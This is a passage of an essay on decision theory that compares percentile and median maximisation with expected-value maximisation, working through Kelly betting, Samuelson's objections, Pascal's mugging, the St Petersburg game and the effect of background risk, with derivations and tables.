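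If the long run is not what supports expected value, something else has to. The commenters on *Against Expected Utility* appealed to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which do not depend on repetition. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* gives a more concrete case for the same conclusion. It compares saving one life for certain with a single 1% chance of saving 1,000, and argues for the gamble in three ways:

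- Suppose that you are indifferent between saving some number of people for sure and a coin flip that saves twice as many or nobody. Seven flips in a row then make one sure life as good as a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is plainly better than that.
- Suppose that the 1,000 are saved if ball 1 comes out of an urn of 100. It makes no difference to Bob, who is one of them, whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him. Move him to ball 2, move others to other balls, and continue until each ball saves ten people. The gamble has become a certainty of saving ten.
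- If 1,000 people are drowning and the sure option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living under the sure option and a 1% chance under the gamble. All of them would want you to gamble.

None of these arguments relies on a second gamble. A median maximiser who faces only this choice would still save the one life, so it has to reject a step in each argument. In the urn argument, nearly all the moves leave the median number saved unchanged, but it jumps from 0 to 1 when the 51st ball receives its first person. It is hard to see why that move should matter when 49 just like it did not. The urn argument seems to me the most damaging of the three, because each step only exchanges one equally likely event for another.

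### Gambles that compound

So far each result has added to a total, but when an agent reinvests its winnings, each result multiplies its wealth. Suppose an agent is repeatedly offered a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, and for now that its utility is proportional to its wealth. Each unit staked returns 1.02 on average, so an expected-value maximiser stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, its average wealth is 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times what it started with. But it has only a 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12%, chance of winning all ten bets and ending with 1,024 times its starting wealth. If it loses any of them it ends with nothing, so the median and the 99th percentile of its final wealth are both zero.

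More rounds make this worse. The average goes on growing by 2% a round, while the chance of having anything nearly halves each time.

A more careful gambler stakes the same fraction f of its current wealth in each round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so after n rounds with k wins it has

(1 + f)ᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

times its starting wealth. The order of the wins makes no difference. For any given f, more wins mean more wealth, so the median wealth is the wealth at the median number of wins, which is np or within one of it. The logarithm of median wealth is therefore about

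n[p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)].

The best f makes the derivative of the bracket zero, so p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and hence f = 2p − 1. With p = 0.51, the gambler should stake 2% of its wealth each time. According to *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*, John L. Kelly derived this fraction in 1956 by maximising the average logarithm of wealth, and it is now named after him.

Here is how different fractions do over 10,000 rounds, as multiples of starting wealth:

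| Stake in each round | 5th percentile | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 2% (Kelly) | 0.28 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 4% | 0.001 | 1.0 | about 3,000 |
| 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 476 million |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | about 10⁸⁶ |

The mean rises with every increase in the stake, while the median peaks at 2% and falls back to about its starting point at 4%. Even at the Kelly stake of 2%, the ratio of the mean to the median doubles about every 3,500 rounds. So with compounding, the median does not converge on expected value, and at every horizon maximizing the median requires a different stake from maximizing the mean.

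The earlier convergence result still applies, but to the logarithm of wealth. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so log wealth is a sum of independent contributions, and its median stays close to its mean. Because the logarithm keeps outcomes in the same order, the median of log wealth is the logarithm of median wealth, which is not generally true of the mean. So a long-run median maximiser that stakes a constant fraction behaves like someone who maximises expected log wealth, and agrees with expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) gives a similar interpretation, in which the average change in log wealth is the rate at which one person's wealth grows over time, whereas the ordinary average pools the fortunes of many people who gamble in parallel.

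In the long run, other percentiles also lead to the Kelly fraction. For the 5th percentile, the best constant stake is zero for fewer than about 6,800 rounds, 0.36% for 10,000 rounds and 1.84% for a million. As the number of rounds grows, the proportion of wins at any fixed percentile approaches 51%, so the best fraction approaches 2%.

The Kelly rule also limits what an agent will risk on a long shot. For a bet that pays b times the stake with probability p, the fraction of wealth to stake is p − (1 − p)/b, which is less than p however large the prize. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, mentions a lottery strategy with an 82.7% edge, for which the Kelly stake is only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth. This protection depends on being free to choose the stake. If a mugger demands a fixed five dollars, an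 agent who maximises expected log utility will still hand it over for a large enough promised fortune, because log utility is unbounded.

### Samuelson against Kelly, and the best policy for the median

Breiman proved in 1961 that, in the limit, the Kelly rule is the best strategy both for reaching a distant target quickly and for having a large fortune after a given number of plays. Ethier showed in 1988, under asymptotic assumptions, that the rule also maximises the median of the gambler's fortune, and in 2004 he showed that this holds more generally.

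Samuelson argued for decades that these properties do not make it the right rule for everyone. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he rejected the belief that maximising expected log wealth approximately maximises expected utility if the sequence is long enough. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he conceded that a Kelly investor would almost certainly beat him in the long run, but held that this was no reason to abandon his own tastes for risk. According to Ross, Samuelson thought that a high probability of being ahead was too weak a basis for calling every other utility function irrational.

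Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct and illustrates one of them with a simulation. An investor started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with a 14% edge. In 1,000 runs of the Kelly strategy, the mean final wealth was $48,135 and the median $17,269, but in the worst run the investor ended with $18. Staking half as much reduced the median to $8,043 and raised the worst result to $145.

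Samuelson's letters to Ziemba contain a sharper example. A stock turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents, with equal probability. Dick has logarithmic utility and keeps half his wealth in the stock, as Kelly recommends. Harriet is more cautious. Her utility is −1 divided by wealth, so she does best by keeping two-ninths of hers in it. Dick's median wealth grows by 25% a period and Harriet's by about 18%, so he will almost certainly be richer in the long run. But by Harriet's utility function, her policy is as good as a certain 11% gain each period, while his is no better than holding cash. Her loss from switching to his policy grows with time, and after ten periods it is as bad for her as losing about 65% of her wealth.

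If Harriet maximised the median of her utility instead of its average, she would make the same choice as Dick. Outcomes rank in the same order whether she measures them by wealth in dollars, the logarithm of wealth or −1 divided by wealth, so the curvature of her utility function would no longer affect her choice. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the curvature represents. If it represents how much less each extra dollar benefits her as she gets richer, then by using the median she ignores information about how bad the unlucky outcomes are.

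The derivation above compares only policies that stake a constant fraction, but the percentile rule ranks all policies and can rank another one above Kelly betting. With one round of the 51% bet, staking everything has a median of 2, since the chance of losing is only 49%. Over ten rounds, staking everything once and then stopping still has a median of 2, while the Kelly bettor's median is about 1.

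Over 10,000 rounds, a median maximiser can do better still. Because the bets pay even odds, it can arrange its stakes to end with 44 times its starting wealth after any chosen 1/44 of the possible sequences of wins and losses, and with nothing after the rest. It chooses the sequences with the most wins, which are those with about 5,100 or more. Because the coin is biased in its favour, these sequences have a combined probability of just over half. Its median final wealth is therefore 44 times its starting wealth, against 7.4 times for Kelly betting, but it ends with nothing almost half the time. Few people would want to follow this policy, and it shows that much of the attractive behaviour of Kelly betting depends on requiring the bettor to stake a constant fraction of wealth.

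He, Jiang and Kou (2021), in *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*, found similar problems in a model where an investor trades continuously until a fixed date. The plan with the best median at the start can require arbitrarily large holdings of shares, and it caps final wealth. The investor will also want to abandon it later, because the plan that maximises the median today generally won't maximise it next year. They therefore looked for plans that the investor would never want to deviate from, assuming the investor will follow the plan afterwards. They considered only plans in which the amount invested is a linear function of wealth.

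For the median, the plans that pass this test set aside a guaranteed sum ξ and invest everything above it in the Kelly portfolio. The same plans maximise the expected value of ln(X − ξ), where X is final wealth, though He and colleagues could prove the equivalence only for their model of the market. The investor has to choose ξ on grounds other than the median, because lowering ξ always raises the median.

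For percentiles below the median, the only such plan is to hold no shares, and above the median there is none. This is because expected growth over a short time t is proportional to t, but the spread is proportional to √t, which is much larger when t is small. Just before the end date, an investor who maximises the 5th percentile therefore wants no risk, and one who maximises the 95th wants as much as possible. Samuelson's colleague had the same problem with his last toss. An agent that maximises the 5th percentile will bet close to the Kelly fraction if it can commit to a constant fraction for a million rounds, but will not bet at all if it reconsiders continuously. The √t term vanishes only at the median, where the investor maximises logarithmic growth above its floor. Someone who maximised expected wealth in the same market would borrow without limit to buy shares, however long the horizon.

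## How rare jackpots and catastrophes enter or escape the percentile

Armstrong's median maximiser refused one deal with a 30% chance of winning but accepted two such deals. Repetition has the same effect when the chance of winning is one in a million, but it takes far more deals. The number needed depends on the percentile and on whether the rare event is good or bad.

### The number of chances it takes

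Suppose an agent faces the same gamble n times, the results are independent, and nothing else in the agent's life is uncertain. If a rare event has probability p each time, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the event is a jackpot, the lives without it are the worst ones, so they fill the distribution from the bottom up to the point (1 − p)ⁿ. The τ-percentile is the utility of a life without a jackpot as long as (1 − p)ⁿ is at least τ. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives the number of chances beyond which the jackpot starts to affect the τ-percentile:

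n ≈ ln(1/τ)/p.

If the event is a catastrophe, the order is reversed. Lives that contain it fill the bottom of the distribution up to the point 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the τ-percentile falls among them once that share reaches τ. This happens at

n ≈ −ln(1 − τ)/p.

The last two columns of the table apply the formulas to an event with a chance of one in a million.

| Percentile | Jackpot threshold | Catastrophe threshold | Jackpot, p = 1 in a million | Catastrophe, p = 1 in a million |
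|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.69/p | 0.69/p | 693,147 | 693,147 |
| 5th | 3.00/p | 0.051/p | 3.0 million | 51,300 |
| 1st | 4.61/p | 0.010/p | 4.6 million | 10,050 |

An agent that maximises the 5th percentile of lifetime utility judges a policy by a life worse than about 95% of those the policy could produce. A 5% lifetime chance of catastrophe is enough to make that life catastrophic, but a jackpot must be more than 95% likely before that life includes one. A jackpot therefore needs about 58 times as many chances to occur as an equally rare catastrophe before it affects the agent's choice. At the 1st percentile the ratio is about 458. High percentiles have the opposite bias. At the 95th, a 5% chance of a jackpot is enough to affect the choice, while a catastrophe must be more than 95% likely.

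Neither formula contains the size of the jackpot or the catastrophe. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, conceded that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death, but thought most of us would judge differently if a nuclear engineer ran the same risk of killing a million people. A percentile maximiser whose total risk is below the threshold treats the two cases alike and will pay nothing to remove either risk.

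### A lottery and a lifetime risk

Each ticket in the lottery that yttrium wanted to be able to play costs 1 unit and has a one in a million chance of paying 10 million, so its expected value is 9 units. If 100 tickets are on offer, a median maximiser buys none, because buying them all would almost certainly lose it 100 units. If 693,146 are on offer, it still buys none, because the chance that none of them wins is just above 50%. With one more ticket on offer, it buys them all. Its median result is then a gain of 9,306,853 units, but it has a just under 50% chance of losing 693,147. If it must fix the number in advance, it buys no more than 693,147 tickets until about 1.68 million are available, when buying them all raises the median number of wins to two.

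*On maximising expected value* uses the same calculation to object to chasing long shots. In its example, a maximiser would have to take the gamble about 7 million times to have a better than even chance of winning even once, which implies a chance of about one in 10 million per attempt.

Even when there are enough tickets for the percentile to include a win, the winnings must still cover the price of all the tickets. If yttrium's prize were 2 million, each ticket would have an expected value of 1. At 3 million tickets, the 5th percentile includes one win, but that win does not cover the cost. An agent that maximises the 5th percentile therefore waits until about 7.75 million tickets are on offer, when that percentile includes four wins.

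Maximising the median can also mean accepting a bet that loses on average. If the prize is only 800,000, each ticket loses 0.2 units on average. But someone who buys 693,147 of them has a median gain of 106,853, despite an expected loss of 138,629. A median maximiser would thus refuse a single ticket in yttrium's very favourable lottery but buy hundreds of thousands of tickets in this unfavourable one.

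A disaster with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year has about a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.9999⁸⁰) of happening at least once in 80 years. It therefore has no effect on the median, the 5th percentile or the 1st percentile of lifetime utility, but it determines the 0.5th percentile. The 1st percentile would change only after 101 years of exposure, the 5th after 513 and the median after more than 6,900.

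Suppose an agent would lose 1 million units in the disaster, and can remove a year's risk with a precaution that uses 1 unit. Taking the precaution in all 80 years uses 80 units and prevents an expected loss of about 8,000. Agents that maximise the median, the 5th percentile or the 1st percentile never take it, and they still wouldn't if the disaster were a million times worse. An agent that maximises the 0.5th percentile takes it in only 30 of the 80 years, because the total risk over the other 50 is 0.499%, just low enough to leave that percentile unaffected.

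Different risks add up in the same way as repeated ones. In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong conceded that a median maximiser that considers seat belts alone will never wear one if the lifetime risk of a fatal crash is below 50%. But people also cross streets, stand near the edges of tall buildings and take other risks, and someone careless about all of them would probably die in some accident. Suppose a completely careless life would bring ten fatal accidents on average, if one could go on having them. A median maximiser then takes enough precautions to cut that figure to just under 0.69, which means about 93% of them if all the risks are equal. Armstrong could therefore say that it takes nearly the same precautions as an expected-value maximiser. As he acknowledged, it still has almost a 50% chance of a fatal accident, which seems a large risk to take to avoid the trivial inconvenience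 of the last 7% of precautions.

Unlike older proposals to ignore any single chance below some cutoff, the percentile rule adds up the risks of a whole life. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's work, Buffon put the cutoff at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and Condorcet put it at 1 in 144,768. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a more principled cutoff. Someone who ran a daily risk of death slightly below Buffon's cutoff would ignore it every day, although after about 19 years they would more likely than not be dead. Under the percentile rule, the accumulated risk would start to affect the 1st percentile after about 101 days and the 5th after about 513.

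### Why the mugger can keep coming back

In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. If each mugger independently had this chance, a median maximiser would start paying once it expected to meet about 6.9 quadrillion of them. Meeting that many would take 220 million years at one a second. Armstrong accepted this consequence and thought paying would be right if there were enough muggers, for "stupidly large values of 'enough'". A commenter replied that someone without $5 billion couldn't pay a billion muggers.

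In fact the muggings are not independent. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) who all pay the mugger. The chance that even one of them receives the promised reward is still tiny, because "Either the mugger has magical powers, or he does not."

Let q be the probability that the world is one in which such muggers can deliver, and let r be the chance that each of them then does so. The chance that n payments bring at least one reward is

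q[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ],

which never exceeds q, however large n becomes. A jackpot with a shared cause can therefore enter the τ-percentile only if q is greater than 1 − τ. For a median maximiser to pay, the odds must favour a world in which muggers have magical powers. At the 5th percentile, the probability of such a world must be above 95%.

Threats, like the one in yttrium's version, can affect the agent's choice only if q is at least τ. An agent that maximises the 5th percentile can ignore every mugger who threatens it as long as it gives less than a 5% probability to a world in which such threats are real. Coming back every day with the same unproven claim doesn't help the mugger, who would have to provide evidence that raises q.

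The same limit applies to more ordinary dangers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a town lies on an undiscovered geological fault, and that if it does, it has a 1% chance of a destructive earthquake each year. As far as the residents know, the risk in the first year is one in 10,000, as in the disaster example. If a risk of that size were independent each year, it would add up to 9.5% over 1,000 years, enough to affect the 5th percentile. But the earthquake risk can never add up to more than 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the town has no fault. Whether the agent takes precautions can therefore depend on why a risk exists as well as on its size.

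A rare jackpot can also stay outside the percentile because the gamble isn't repeated enough. In Kosonen's dialogue "Pascal's Hell", Satan offers to flip a coin for humanity every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, and heads means bliss. The coin is so biased that the chance of at least one heads in 20 million flips is one in Graham's number, which is far larger than a googolplex. By the end of those flips, the Sun will have made the Earth uninhabitable. But the promised bliss is so vast that Pascal, who maximises expected value, accepts every flip. Kosonen uses the case against the long-run defence of expected value, since the policy of refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better. A percentile maximiser refuses for the same reason, unless its percentile is extraordinarily close to the top.

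### Payoffs without a usable average

All the gambles so far have had a finite expected value. The median can also rank gambles without one, such as those with a Cauchy distribution, which Armstrong considered an advantage.

A Cauchy distribution has a centre m and a width w, and half of its results lie within w of the centre. Its τ-percentile is

m + w·tan(π(τ − ½)).

The median is m, the 5th percentile is m − 6.3w and the 1st is m − 31.8w. The average of n plays has the same distribution as a single play, so each percentile of the total is n times the same percentile for one play. An agent that maximises the 5th percentile and refuses one play will therefore also refuse a million. A median maximiser accepts one play or a million whenever m is above zero, however wide the distribution is.

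One of Armstrong's commenters replied that a distribution without a mean is the wrong model of a world that ought to have one. Real payoffs presumably do have limits, but the average can still be hard to use. Take a Cauchy distribution with scale w, centred on zero, and cut it off at −M and M, where M is very large. The average is zero. If the cuts are at −M and 2M instead, the average is about 0.22w, and moving the upper cut further out raises it without limit. To use the average, the agent has to know where the most extreme payoffs stop, whereas the median stays close to zero whichever of these cuts the agent assumes.

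For the St Petersburg game, the threshold formula explains why the median price per game rises with the number of games, n. A prize of 2ᵏ has probability 1/2ᵏ, so it is more likely than not to appear once n exceeds about 0.69 × 2ᵏ. A series of n games therefore typically includes prizes up to roughly n. Each prize level up to that point contributes about n units, because there are about n/2ᵏ wins of 2ᵏ each. There are about log₂ n such levels, so the total is about n log₂ n, or log₂ n per game.

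William Feller proved a precise version of this in 1945. As n grows, the total divided by n log₂ n becomes almost certain to be close to 1. This suggests log₂ n as a fair price per game. But in *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers*, Csörgő and Simons show that this price favours the player, who comes out ahead about 79% of the time when n is large. Feller's price is therefore close to the 21st percentile of the winnings per game, and the median is about log₂ n + 2.6. Csörgő and Simons doubt that most sane bankers would accept even the median price, since they would risk unlimited losses for a limited gain.

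Nicolaus Bernoulli thought any sane person would happily sell the right to play once for the equivalent of 40 units at these prizes. A median maximiser would sell it for anything above 2. It would value the games at 40 each only if it could play about 180 billion of them.

Sharing can also raise the median. If two people each play once and split their winnings equally, each one's median rises from 2 to 3. Csörgő and Simons show that the split stochastically dominates playing alone, so no percentile is worse. Such dominance would be impossible if the average were finite, because splitting would leave the average unchanged. With three players, an equal split raises the median to 4, but it also raises the chance of receiving less than 8 from 75% to 76.2%. Someone who maximises the 76th percentile would therefore rather play alone than split three ways.

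*The median-based resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2019) proposes resolving the paradox by using the median payout of repeated games. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) objects to replacing the single game with a series, because the question was about one game and because a price that grows with log₂ n for n games still has no upper limit. The percentile rule avoids the first objection because it also gives a price for one game, but it doesn't avoid the second.

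### Whose horizon counts

Since the thresholds depend on n, the verdict depends on how many gambles the agent counts together. An agent that plans one year at a time and maximises the 0.5th percentile will ignore the yearly disaster every year, because its risk is only 0.01%. A person who maximises the 1st percentile of lifetime utility will also ignore it, because the risk over 80 years is about 0.8%. But a couple who face independent risks and maximise the 1st percentile of their joint utility will take precautions, because their combined risk over those years is about 1.6%.

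An agency that acts for a million such people can expect about 8,000 disasters. If it maximises the median of their total utility, it buys the precaution for all but 86 of them, even though each of the million would refuse it if they maximised the median of their own utility. Kosonen's *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021) describes the same mismatch for views that treat very small probabilities as zero. On these views, an option can give each person a better prospect without being better for the population.

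Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, discusses how machines should handle risk when they make decisions for people. In one example, a rescue centre must choose between an accident where it will certainly save one person and another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. She thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue, and a median maximiser would too. But a designer who sets the policy for 100 independent cases would save 150 people on average by always taking the gamble, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that machines acting for individual users should sometimes be cautious, but those acting for designers or regulators should maximise expected value.

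An agent may need many cases before it accepts a gamble with a small advantage. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 on average. A median maximiser takes that gamble if it decides 100 cases at once, but an agent that maximises the 5th percentile would need about 13,700 cases.

In another of her examples, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two if it changes lanes. For a single car, the median, the 5th percentile and the 1st percentile are all zero deaths either way, so the rule gives no guidance. Over 100,000 independent cases, always changing lanes reduces the expected deaths from 300 to 200 and gives a better result at each of those percentiles. But independence is a strong assumption, because cars with the same software may all misjudge the risk in the same way.

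Kosonen's thesis describes a case in which people together bring about a disaster because each ignores small chances. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success and a small cost, but if enough operators launch theirs, one will probably succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.3% chance. An operator who maximises the median launches only if exactly 230 others do, because only the 231st launch brings the chance of a collision below 50%.

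A single agency in charge of all 1,000 systems would do better, but not always well. If it maximised the median, it would launch 231 systems and accept nearly a 50% chance of a collision. If it maximised the 5th percentile, it would launch 998. If it maximised the 1st percentile, it would launch none, because even 1,000 launches would leave a 5% chance of a collision and so could not improve that percentile. Because a collision is the default outcome, the threshold formula treats preventing it as a jackpot, and a jackpot must be more probable to raise a lower percentile. An agency that chose such a low percentile out of caution would therefore not try to prevent the collision.

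Kosonen suggests that people who ignore small chances should consider whether everyone together has a reasonable chance of making a difference. yttrium's instruction to suppose that everyone with the same thinking procedure uses the same algorithm partly does this. According to Kosonen, evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what it indicates about the choices of similar people, could have a similar effect. But she notes that this requires deciding who counts as part of the group, including whether small children, animals or intelligent aliens do. A commenter on the forum post also asked why an individual should care about the combined probability, since no single person can choose what the whole group does.

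Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that we should make each choice in light of the whole series of decisions it belongs to, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want the highest expected value each time across a long series. A percentile maximiser must still work out which series a choice belongs to, and the answer can reverse the decision. An expected-value maximiser doesn't need to, because a ticket with an expected value of 9 is worth buying whether it is the only one or one of a million.

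## Why uncertainty about the rest of a life limits what a gamble is worth

The thresholds for rare events apply when nothing else in the agent's life is uncertain. In that case, a single chance of a jackpot doesn't change the median unless its probability is at least about one half. But most lives are uncertain in other ways. This background uncertainty lets even a one in a million chance move every percentile a little, but it also limits the size of that change, however large the prize.

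### The shift formula

Let F(z) be the probability that everything else in the agent's life adds up to z or less. Let f be the density, which measures how closely the possible totals crowd around a given value, and let m be the τ-percentile, so that F(m) = τ. Now give the agent an independent chance p of gaining V. If it wins, its total is z or less only if the rest of its life comes to z − V or less. The probability of ending at z or below is therefore

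(1 − p)F(z) + pF(z − V).

At the old percentile m, this equals τ − p[τ − F(m − V)], which is slightly less than τ. The new percentile must be high enough to make up the difference, and moving up by a small amount δ adds about δf(m) to the probability. So the percentile rises by about

δ ≈ p[τ − F(m − V)]/f(m).

The bracket is the probability that the rest of the agent's life is worth between m − V and m. Winning the prize lifts the total from below the percentile m to above it only in these cases.

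If V is small, the bracket is about V × f(m), so the shift is about pV, the expected value of the gamble. As V grows, F(m − V) falls towards zero and the shift approaches pτ/f(m), which it cannot exceed. For a loss, V is negative, and the percentile falls by at most p(1 − τ)/f(m).

Suppose the background is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A chance p of a jackpot raises the median by at most 1.25σp, and the same chance of a disaster lowers it by at most the same amount. The jackpot raises the 5th percentile by at most 0.48σp, while the disaster can lower it by up to 9.2σp. The table applies the formula to a 0.1% chance when σ is 1,000.

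| Size of gain or loss | Expected value | Shift in median | Rise in 5th percentile from gain | Fall in 5th percentile from loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 9.2 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1.25 | 0.48 | 9.2 |

Increasing a prize beyond about three standard deviations adds almost nothing to the gamble's value. Under the 5th percentile, a loss of 3,000 counts for nearly three times its expected value, and only losses above about 9,200 count for less than their expected value. The largest possible effect of a disaster is 19 times that of an equally likely jackpot, because the ratio of the two is (1 − τ)/τ, or 0.95/0.05. Manski's forecaster, whose best forecast was the 5th percentile, faced the same ratio of penalties.

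### What the mugger can get

yttrium expected the mugger's threat to affect the median less than the loss of five dollars would. The formula shows when that is true. Suppose the mugger wants 5 units and σ is 1,000. Paying lowers every percentile by 5, and the promised reward raises the median by at most 1,253p, so a median maximiser pays only if p is above roughly 0.4%. An agent that maximises the 5th percentile needs a probability of about 1%. If the mugger threatens a disaster instead of promising a reward, the median maximiser's threshold is again 0.4%, but the 5th-percentile maximiser pays once the threat has a probability of about 0.05%.

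In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. At that probability, no promised reward could raise Pascal's median lifetime utility by more than about one ten-trillionth of a unit.

A standard deviation of 1,000 is not unusual if the units are dollars. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, estimate that the wealth of someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 by the end of the day and $15,000 by the end of the year. An investor who cared only about median wealth at the end of the day would pay $5 for a chance at a fortune only if that chance were at least 0.4%. If they cared about median wealth at the end of the year instead, a 0.027% chance would be enough.

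### Small favourable gambles

Mu and colleagues' main result concerns much more ordinary gambles, such as a coin toss that wins $11 or loses $10. If wealth is uncertain enough, adding the toss gives a stochastically dominant distribution, so no percentile gets worse. A standard deviation of $156 is enough if wealth follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly heavy tails. A logistic distribution, which looks more like a normal curve, requires $200. A normal distribution has thinner tails, which makes it harder to keep the extremely low percentiles from getting worse. For that case, Mu and colleagues assume that wealth averages $100,000 and can't fall below zero, and find that a standard deviation of $3,319 is enough.

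An agent that maximises one particular percentile may need less background uncertainty to accept the toss. With a normally distributed background, an agent that maximises the 5th percentile accepts once σ is above roughly $180. Without background uncertainty it would refuse, because the 5th percentile of the toss alone is a loss of $10.

Mu and colleagues cite research in which 71% of clients at a US bank turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500, although their median wealth was above $10 million. Mu and colleagues conclude that such people either violate stochastic dominance or judge the gamble apart from the rest of their finances. The second explanation seems more likely, which is another reason not to treat choices between isolated gambles as evidence about the lifetime rule.

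Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses the same kind of background uncertainty to defend a more permissive theory, on which an agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. In one of his examples, a gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life and a chance p of saving two, so its expected value is positive if p is above 25%. If the background value follows a Laplace distribution with a 95% chance of falling within 500 lives of its centre, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing once p is above about 25.23%, so an agent can accept it whichever percentile they use.

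Tarsney also proves that a gamble cannot be dominant, however large its payoff, if the chance of that payoff is below a certain threshold, and that this threshold falls as the background distribution widens. For the 5-unit mugging with a normal background and σ = 1,000, the threshold is at least about 0.2%. Below that, paying lowers at least some percentiles, whatever the mugger promises. Both theories require unrelated facts about the rest of the world to affect whether a gamble is worth taking, and some people will object to this.

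### The influence function

Statisticians describe the limit on the percentile's response with the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1968. It measures how fast a statistic changes as a tiny share of the distribution moves to a single point x. *Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2009) gives a percentile's influence function as τ/f(m) if x is above m, and −(1 − τ)/f(m) if x is at or below m. Multiplying these values by p gives the two caps above. The influence function of the average is x minus the average, which has no limit.

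Firpo and colleagues estimate how a small rise in union membership would affect a given percentile of wages. They take the difference between union and non-union workers' chances of earning more than that percentile and divide it by the density of wages there. The shift formula does the same calculation, with possible lives in place of workers and winning the prize in place of joining a union.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that a bounded influence function suggests robustness to small contamination, while an unbounded one reveals sensitivity to extreme observations. Robustness is useful in statistics because an extreme observation may be a recording error, but in a decision the extreme outcome may be a real possibility that the agent has judged correctly. Lumifer, a commenter on *Median utility rather than mean?*, made this point with a policy whose possible outcomes are one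 pony, two ponies or the conversion of the universe into paperclips, with one pony as the median. Lumifer doubted that indifference to outliers was good when the numbers represent utility.

The influence function explains why an agent using the percentile rule refuses a mugger's offer, but it doesn't justify the refusal. The analogy with bad data is closer if the agent distrusts its own estimates of tiny probabilities. But Bostrom stipulated Pascal's probability, and the coin in the St Petersburg game is fair, so the agent has no such reason for distrust in either case.

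### When the probability is large

The shift formula assumes that p is small. If p is larger but still below 50%, and the jackpot exceeds everything else at stake, the new median is the point z at which (1 − p)F(z) = 0.5. APMason's gamble has a 49% chance of gaining a million units and a 51% chance of losing 5. As yttrium replied, z is then the old 98th percentile. Subtracting the loss of 5 gives the new median.

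For a normal background, that point is 2.06σ above the old median. If σ is 1,000, accepting the gamble raises the median by about 2,057 units after subtracting the loss of 5. The agent accepts whenever σ is above about 2.4.

CuSithBell was not convinced and tried an example with 200 agents, half of whom start with 10 units and half with 0. After the gamble, 51 have −5, 51 have 5 and the other 98 have won enormous amounts. If these are 200 equally likely lives of one agent, its median rises from 0 to 5, so it should accept. If the better-off half had started with only 4, the median would have fallen to −1. Another commenter, faul_sname, first suggested that a spread of more than 5 units would be enough, and later that the method needed a variance of at least 10,000 to work properly. If the background uncertainty is normally distributed, a variance of 6 is enough for this gamble.

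Alex Mennen made a similar point about death in the comments on *Median utility rather than mean?*. If an agent has a 49% chance of dying, the outcomes in which it dies fill the bottom 49% of the distribution, so the median life is worse than about 98% of the lives in which it survives. Mennen had earlier imagined a button that kills the agent with 49% probability and otherwise pays $5. A median maximiser presses it if it faces no other uncertainty, but refuses if the value of the lives in which it survives has a standard deviation of more than about $2.40.

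Armstrong argued that a median maximiser behaves better when it faces many decisions. Mennen suspected that future decisions helped only by making the outcome more uncertain. The calculation supports him, since the agent in the button case makes only one choice.

Background uncertainty can also help CuSithBell's dying person, who stays put because going for help has only a one in three chance of success. Staying put is the right choice by the median if the person's total is the same in every life that ends in death now. But if the person also cares about something uncertain that death doesn't settle, such as how their children will fare, going for help moves the median to the 75th percentile of the lives that end in death, less the discomfort. With a normal background, the person goes if the standard deviation σ is more than about 1.5 times the discomfort.

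However, the background doesn't make the median respond sensibly to large risks. The next table shows how much the median rises with a chance of gaining a million units, or falls with an equal chance of losing a million, with σ still at 1,000.

| Probability | Exact shift in median | Shift formula for small chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 140 | 125 |
| 25% | 431 | 313 |
| 40% | 967 | 501 |
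| 49% | 2,062 | 614 |
| 49.99% | 3,540 | 627 |
| 50.01% | 996,460 | 627 |

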